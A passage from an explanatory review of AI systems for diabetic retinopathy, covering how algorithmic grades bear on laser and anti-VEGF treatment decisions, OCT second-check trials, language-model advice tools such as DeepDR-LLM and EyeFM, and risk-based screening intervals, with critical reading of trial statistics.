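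Having a person recheck the flagged photographs would remove many false positives, as in Singapore's cost model, but it would also delay the result. A programme could avoid that delay by telling patients the algorithm's result at once and booking an appointment a week or two ahead. A resident could reread the photographs in the meantime and cancel clearly unnecessary visits. In Tanzania, though, the programme would have to cancel by phone, so the patients hardest to reach that way would be the most likely to make a trip they didn't need.

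## What a grade contributes to a treatment decision

A patient who reaches the eye clinic may need laser treatment within days, injections for several years, or only another appointment. The algorithm's grade narrows these options but is rarely enough to choose between them, because the specialist also needs information that a photograph does not contain.

### What the specialist needs to know

| Information | Does a photograph's grade supply it? | Decision that depends on it |
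|---|---|---|
| Stage of the retinopathy | Yes, if the software reports all five grades | Whether to treat, or how soon to look again |
| Whether new vessels are active | Partly, because the five-step scale does not separate growing vessels from ones that laser has stabilized | Whether to treat now |
| Swelling at the center of the macula | Only indirectly, from exudates | Whether to consider injections |
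| Visual acuity | No | Whether to inject a swollen eye or watch it |
| Whether the patient will keep coming back | No | Laser or injections |

An autonomous product may report only whether the patient needs a referral, so the specialist must also determine the stage. Flat photographs may also hide the scar tissue that grows with new vessels, according to *Current Landscape and Future Perspectives of Diabetic Retinopathy Therapy*, a 2026 review. The specialist looks for this tissue, which can detach the retina, before deciding whether to operate.

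### New vessels: laser or injections

A change of grade matters most for treatment when an eye moves from grade 3 to grade 4 because new vessels have appeared. An early US trial, the Diabetic Retinopathy Study, showed that laser treatment reduced severe vision loss in such eyes. *Endocrinology concepts for diabetic retinopathy care* (2026) credits that trial with making laser the standard treatment. The usual form is panretinal photocoagulation.

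The DRCR Retina Network, a North American group that runs treatment trials, tested injections as an alternative to laser treatment in Protocol S. The trial enrolled 305 adults with proliferative disease in 394 eyes (*Review of Studies Comparing Panretinal Photocoagulation and Anti-Vascular Endothelial Growth Factor Therapy*). Doctors treated 203 eyes with laser and 191 with ranibizumab, an anti-VEGF drug injected every four weeks at first and then according to set rules. After two years, eyes in the injection group had gained 2.8 letters on the eye chart, and eyes in the laser group had gained 0.2 (*Update on Diagnosis and Treatment of Diabetic Retinopathy*). The difference is less than one five-letter line on the chart, but it was enough to show that injections were no worse than laser.

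Gross, Glassman and colleagues (2018) reported in *Five-Year Outcomes of Panretinal Photocoagulation vs Intravitreous Ranibizumab for Proliferative Diabetic Retinopathy* that visual acuity was also similar five years after laser treatment or ranibizumab injections. Among eyes that had no macular edema at the start, 22% in the injection group and 38% in the laser group developed edema that impaired vision, according to Linnehan's *Long-term results support PRP or ranibizumab for diabetic retinopathy* (2018). Injections also led to fewer retinal detachments, while laser required fewer visits.

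New vessels in a photograph are therefore a good reason to treat, but they do not help the specialist choose a treatment. Adam Glassman, one of the trial's investigators, told Linnehan that the patient's likelihood of returning should affect the choice. The effect of laser mostly lasts, but a patient who stops coming for injections loses the drug's protection. Even in the trial, only 66% of participants, excluding deaths, completed five years (Linnehan (2018), in *Long-term results support PRP or ranibizumab for proliferative diabetic retinopathy*). In places like Kilimanjaro, where most people with referable disease attended no appointment within eight weeks, a doctor has a strong reason to use laser while the patient is there.

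Two eyes with the same grade can receive different treatment depending on what OCT shows. In Protocol S, eyes with macular edema received ranibizumab whichever group they were in, so a grade of "proliferative" did not by itself determine which eyes were injected.

### Severe disease without new vessels

Eyes with severe non-proliferative disease often develop new vessels or macular edema, so injecting them early seems sensible. Two trials tested this with aflibercept, another anti-VEGF drug. PANORAMA enrolled 402 patients with moderately severe or severe disease (ETDRS levels 47 and 53) and no macular edema. Protocol W enrolled 328 patients with moderate to severe disease at 64 sites in the United States and Canada (Glance, 2023). In both trials, the comparison group received sham injections, in which the doctor imitates an injection without piercing the eye. The figures below for PANORAMA's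 two treatment schedules come from *Update on Management of Non-proliferative Diabetic Retinopathy without Diabetic Macular Edema*.

| | Sham | Early aflibercept |
|---|---|---|
| PANORAMA: severity improved by two steps or more at two years | 12.8% | 62.2% (every 16 weeks), 50.0% (every 8 weeks, then as needed) |
| PANORAMA: new vessels or central macular edema at two years | 50.4% | 16.3% (every 16 weeks), 18.7% (every 8 weeks, then as needed) |
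| Protocol W: new vessels or central macular edema by four years | 56.9% | 33.9% |
| Protocol W: average change in vision at four years | −2.4 letters | −2.7 letters |
| Protocol W: average number of aflibercept injections | 3 | 11 |

In Protocol W, early aflibercept injections clearly improved the appearance of the retina and prevented complications but showed no benefit for sight. Eyes in the sham group received aflibercept if a complication developed, and they ended up seeing about as well as eyes treated early. For every 100 eyes, early treatment required about 800 extra injections over four years and prevented about 23 complications, or roughly 35 injections per complication prevented. Each injection carries a small risk, Jennifer Sun of the Joslin Diabetes Center told Medical Xpress in *Early anti-VEGF treatment of diabetic retinopathy yields no benefit to visual acuity* (2023).

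Maturi, Glassman and Josic (2023), in *Four-Year Visual Outcomes in the Protocol W Randomized Trial of Intravitreous Aflibercept*, concluded that preventive injections may not generally be warranted in these patients. Maturi told HCPLive that the best approach is to monitor patients regularly and treat "only as needed". That advice depends on the monitoring, since patients in the sham group saw an eye doctor every few months and could have complications treated early. A patient with grade 3 disease who misses three years of visits is in a much worse position, but preventive injections would not suit that patient either, because they also require regular visits.

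When a patient's grade rises from 2 to 3, the physician should usually schedule the next appointment sooner but not start treatment. Protocol W also gives a reason not to use an algorithm's grade to judge whether a drug is working, because the grade can improve by several steps while the patient sees no better than an untreated patient would.

### Swelling in an eye that still sees well

Trials of treatment for macular edema have selected patients by OCT and visual acuity. Protocol I, which showed an advantage for ranibizumab, enrolled 691 patients whose central retina was at least 250 micrometers thick on OCT. *Relationship between duration and extent of oedema and visual acuity outcome* gives the required visual acuity as 24 to 78 letters, or roughly 20/320 to 20/32.

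Protocol V enrolled eyes with central swelling and visual acuity of 20/25 or better (at least 79 letters). It compared immediate aflibercept, immediate laser and initial observation, and found no significant difference in vision after two years. *Initial observation or treatment for diabetic macular oedema with good visual acuity* explains that observation could cost less and spare patients the risks of injections.

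Two patients can thus have the same exudates near the center of the macula in their photographs and the same swelling on OCT, but need different care. A doctor can reasonably monitor a patient who reads 85 letters with the affected eye, but would usually give injections to one who reads 60. The software cannot distinguish these cases unless someone also enters the patient's visual acuity.

### Software that reads the OCT scan

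Graders and software working from photographs also suspect macular edema in many eyes that do not have it. *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics* (2026) reports a pooled sensitivity of 92.6% and specificity of 91.1% for software that detects macular edema in photographs, compared with 95.9% and 97.9% for software that reads OCT scans. About 7% of people with diabetes have macular edema, according to Clement Tham of the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK). Among 1,000 people with diabetes, the photograph software would correctly flag about 65 and wrongly flag about 83, compared with about 67 and 20 for the OCT software.

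Zhang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Based OCT System to Detect Diabetic Macular Edema*, tested OCT software as a second check on patients whose photographs had raised suspicion. In the first stage, they ran it on scans from 603 patients at a Hong Kong hospital without letting the results affect anyone's care. The software rejected 86 of 1,200 scans as ungradable and marked 49 of the remaining 1,114 as uncertain. It had a sensitivity of 98.8% and a specificity of 90.7%.

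The second stage was a randomized trial of 276 patients whom the territory's screening programme suspected of having macular edema. In the control group, the photograph alone led to a referral, as in normal practice. The other group also had an OCT scan, and ophthalmologists read the screening report and the software's report before deciding whether to refer.

| | Photograph only | Photograph, OCT software and ophthalmologist |
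|---|---|---|
| Patients | 139 | 137 |
| Referred | 139 (100%) | 54 (39.4%) |
| Had macular edema | 43 | 41 |
| Referred without macular edema | 96 | 13 |
| Share of referrals that were unnecessary | 69.1% | 24.1% |

The last row was the trial's main outcome, and the researchers tested it for noninferiority. A noninferiority trial tests whether the new method could be worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The margin was 20 percentage points, so the OCT pathway could have produced a somewhat higher share of unnecessary referrals and still passed. The share fell by 45 points (95% confidence interval 31.9 to 58.2), far better than noninferiority requires. The test was easy to pass because everyone in the control group was referred, so a sensible second check could hardly do worse.

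Missed disease matters more for safety, and the OCT pathway missed none of its 41 cases of macular edema. With so few cases, though, the true sensitivity could be as low as about 91%. The software classified 39 patients as positive and 17 as uncertain, so at least two of the 41 patients with macular edema were not among the positives. They were presumably classified as uncertain, which is a good reason to have software refer uncertain scans to a person.

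The trial cannot separate the software's contribution from the scan's because the control group had no OCT before referral. An ophthalmologist or trained technician reading the scans without software might also have removed most of the false alarms. For ethical reasons, every participant eventually saw a specialist, so Retina Today (September 2026) called the referral decisions in the OCT group "effectively hypothetical". The trial therefore did not measure whether clinics became less crowded or patients got treatment sooner. One of the researchers hopes the system could shorten waits by six months to a year. Several of the researchers have ties to industry and two hold related patents, according to HealthDay (2026).

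### Advice to primary care doctors

A grade can also contribute to the treatment of the diabetes itself. In *Integrated image-based deep learning and language models for primary diabetes care*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) built DeepDR-LLM, a system that grades photographs and passes the results to a language model. The language model also receives the patient's history and laboratory tests, and writes advice on matters such as diet and medication. The researchers trained it further on 371,763 recommendations that doctors had written for real patients.

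In one experiment, the researchers generated recommendations with the correct retinal diagnosis, with the software's diagnosis, and with no retinal diagnosis. Physicians rated the recommendations about equally good with the software's diagnosis and the correct one, but significantly worse with none. So the retinal diagnosis improved the advice, and the software's errors were not common or serious enough to make it noticeably worse.

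Evaluators found no inappropriate content in 71% of the model's English recommendations, the same share as for a primary care doctor. They judged 57% of the model's recommendations to carry a low likelihood of harm, compared with 55% of the doctor's. The model did better in Chinese, with 88% against 60%, but each comparison involved only one doctor.

The researchers then used the system at a health center in eastern China. For six weeks in 2023, 12 doctors gave advice as usual. For the next six weeks, the same doctors wrote their own recommendations, read the system's, and then edited theirs. More patients with referable retinopathy saw an ophthalmologist in the second period, and the median time before they went fell from seven days to four.

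Patients with newly diagnosed diabetes answered questionnaires about their habits. The group with the system reported significantly better adherence to medication after both two and four weeks. The other significant differences changed between the two surveys. At two weeks, the group reported eating fewer refined grains, drinking less alcohol and exercising more, but at four weeks the differences were more fruit, fewer starchy vegetables and more frequent blood sugar checks. This change suggests that some of them were chance findings among many comparisons.

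Li, Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the study was not randomized, relied on patients' own accounts and did not follow the progression of retinopathy. Better control of blood sugar could protect the retina over several years, but a four-week study is too short to show whether it did.

### The EyeFM trial

EyeFM is a general assistant for ophthalmologists, trained on 14.5 million eye images of five types and clinical text. *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology* (Ashraf, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of EyeFM that Wu and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in 2025. The trial included 668 patients at one retinal screening center in China, and sixteen ophthalmologists worked either with EyeFM or without it.

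| | With EyeFM | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 92.2% | 75.4% |
| Score for completeness and consistency of reports | 37 | 33 |
| Patients who followed advice on managing their condition | 70.1% | 49.1% |
| Patients who followed advice on referral | 33.7% | 20.2% |

Unlike DeepDR-LLM's test in the clinic, this trial was randomized and masked, so the improvement in diagnosis is more convincing. With only about eight doctors in each group, a few unusually good or poor readers could have shifted the results, though probably not by 17 points. Patient behavior also improved, even though patients in both groups saw an ophthalmologist's report. More accurate or complete reports may have made the advice more persuasive, but the published comparison does not show why behavior improved.

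Even with EyeFM, two-thirds of the patients did not follow the referral advice. Ashraf and colleagues note that the trial did not measure long-term vision, disease progression or use of health services. Sayoko Moroi of Ohio State University, whose colleagues read images for the project, cautioned that screening images cannot replace in-person measurements such as eye pressure (Trinoskey, in *Clinical trial shows “eye care copilot” can improve retinal disease diagnoses*).

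### Deciding when to photograph again

For most people with diabetes, the only eye care decision after a photograph is when to take the next one. In *A deep learning system for predicting time to progression of diabetic retinopathy*, Dai, Sheng and colleagues (2024) trained a network called DeepDR Plus to estimate how long an eye will take to get worse, up to five years ahead. They measured its accuracy with the concordance index, the probability of correctly predicting which of two patients will progress sooner, where 0.5 means guessing. The index was 0.823 for the photograph alone and 0.696 for clinical data alone, such as age and blood sugar. Combining the two raised it only slightly, to 0.833.

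Two eyes with no visible retinopathy have the same grade, but the network can rank one as more likely to develop the disease, apparently based on the shape of the vessels and the area around the center of the macula.

Dai and colleagues applied the system to records of 2,185 Chinese adults with diabetes. They calculated that if each patient had followed the interval it suggested, the average gap between photographs would have been 31.97 months instead of 12, a 62% reduction in screening frequency. Detection of vision-threatening disease would have been late in 0.18% of patients.

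That reduction appears to be too large. It matches the result of dividing 12 by the average interval of 31.97 months, but the number of photographs depends on each patient's own interval. If one patient comes every year and another every five years, their average interval is three years, but together they need 1.2 photographs a year, or 0.6 each, instead of the one-third that the average suggests. The system would have recommended a one-year interval for 30.62% of patients, two years for 20.00%, three for 19.63%, four for 11.85% and five for 17.89%. The number of photographs per patient per year is then

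$$0.3062 + \frac{0.2000}{2} + \frac{0.1963}{3} + \frac{0.1185}{4} + \frac{0.1789}{5} \approx 0.54$$

The programme would take about 46% fewer photographs than with annual screening. That is still a large saving.

The rate of late detection also looks lower than it is, because the denominator includes everyone whose eyes never got worse. The 0.18% is four people, and for any worsening of retinopathy, detection would have been late for 23 people, or 1.05% of patients. Retinopathy progressed in 341 of the 4,370 eyes. Those 341 eyes belonged to between 171 and 341 people, so the system's schedule would have delayed detection in roughly 7% to 13% of the patients who got worse. Most of these delays probably involved mild disease and would have done little harm.

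Dai and colleagues write that applying the system "improves clinical outcomes", but acknowledge that nobody used it in clinical practice. They sorted past patients into high-risk and low-risk groups and compared their outcomes. The calculation assumes that patients told to return in five years will do so, but many patients miss appointments only weeks away. A programme could test this by randomly assigning low-risk patients to annual or longer screening intervals and counting late diagnoses and dropouts in each group.

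### Software that recommends injections

Some researchers are trying to predict the choice of treatment. In a study described in Retina Today, Yoon and colleagues combined OCT images with clinical information from 107 patients with macular edema. Their model predicted which eyes would respond well to three monthly injections. In internal tests it had an AUC of 0.962 and outperformed retina specialists and trainees. The AUC fell to 0.764 on later patients from the same hospital and to 0.728 on patients from another hospital. A doctor who withheld injections because of the internal result would be making a serious mistake, since the model would often be wrong about new patients.

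Other software advises whether to repeat an injection. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD* (Rothaus, Grün and colleagues, 2026) compared such advice with specialists' decisions in age-related macular degeneration, which is also treated with anti-VEGF injections. The software used only the current OCT scan to recommend "inject" or "watch-and-wait", while the specialists also knew the patient's visual acuity, earlier scans and the time since the last injection. Leaving out acuity would be a particular weakness in diabetic macular edema, where good vision can justify waiting.

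The Ophthalmologist's *AI in Retina* (2026) summarizes a survey of 181 patients about AI making retreatment decisions in macular disease. The error rate (34.4%) and whether a second reader checked the result (33.6%) mattered most to their confidence. They showed no significant preference for a human or an AI system as the first reader, and many suggested that a person should make the final decision with the system's support. The sample is small and may not represent other patients, and respondents may feel differently when faced with an AI recommendation to stop treatment.

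### Treatment given and sight saved

Better diagnosis, attendance and advice should lead to better treatment, but few studies have followed patients that far. *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology*, a 2026 review, found few randomized trials of AI in eye care and noted that most studies measure accuracy instead of patient outcomes. Leigh and colleagues' review of referral attendance pooled only the share of patients who attended. The table shows how far the main studies followed their patients.

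| Study | Diagnosis or referral decision | Patient behavior | Eye treatment and sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCT software, Hong Kong | Fewer unnecessary referrals, on paper | Not tested, since everyone saw a specialist | No evidence of a change |
| DeepDR-LLM, China | More accurate grading in a separate test | More and earlier visits, and some better self-reported habits | Not measured |
| EyeFM, China | More accurate diagnosis | More patients followed advice | Long-term vision not measured |
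| DeepDR Plus, China | Longer intervals, calculated from past records | Not tested | Not tested |
| SELENA+, Tanzania | Accuracy compared with human graders | Attendance roughly doubled | Treatment was a planned secondary outcome, but the trial was too small to settle it |

None of these studies shows that an algorithm's grade led to more treatment for the patients who needed it or preserved their sight. The evidence that it does either is indirect. Software finds disease, an immediate result brings more patients to the clinic, and trials show that laser and injections work for some of them. Each step has decent evidence, but a programme can lose patients between steps, for example if the clinic has no laser or the patient cannot pay for injections.

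The Tanzanian trial shows why direct evidence of an effect on sight is hard to get. Cleland and colleagues planned for about 266 people with referable disease in each group, so a 17.7-percentage-point gain in attendance means about 47 more people at the clinic. In the same team's accuracy test, about a quarter of the Tanzanian patients with referable disease (93 of 379) had proliferative disease. At that rate, only about 12 of the 47 would have had new vessels that needed prompt treatment, and some others would have had macular edema. Preventing blindness in a few of those 12 would barely change the average vision of a group of more than 1,000 people. To detect an effect on sight, a trial would need many more participants and several years of follow-up.

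Researchers could more easily compare treatment in clinics with and without the software, by counting the share of people with active new vessels who received laser or injections within a few weeks of the photograph. Laser is known to prevent severe vision loss in these eyes, so a higher share in the clinics with the software would be good evidence of saved sight, even without years of vision tests. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Screening for Patients With Diabetic Retinopathy and Age-Related Macular Degeneration* (Kuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a randomized trial under ordinary conditions in Taiwanese family medicine and geriatric clinics, where patients' later hospital records could provide those figures.
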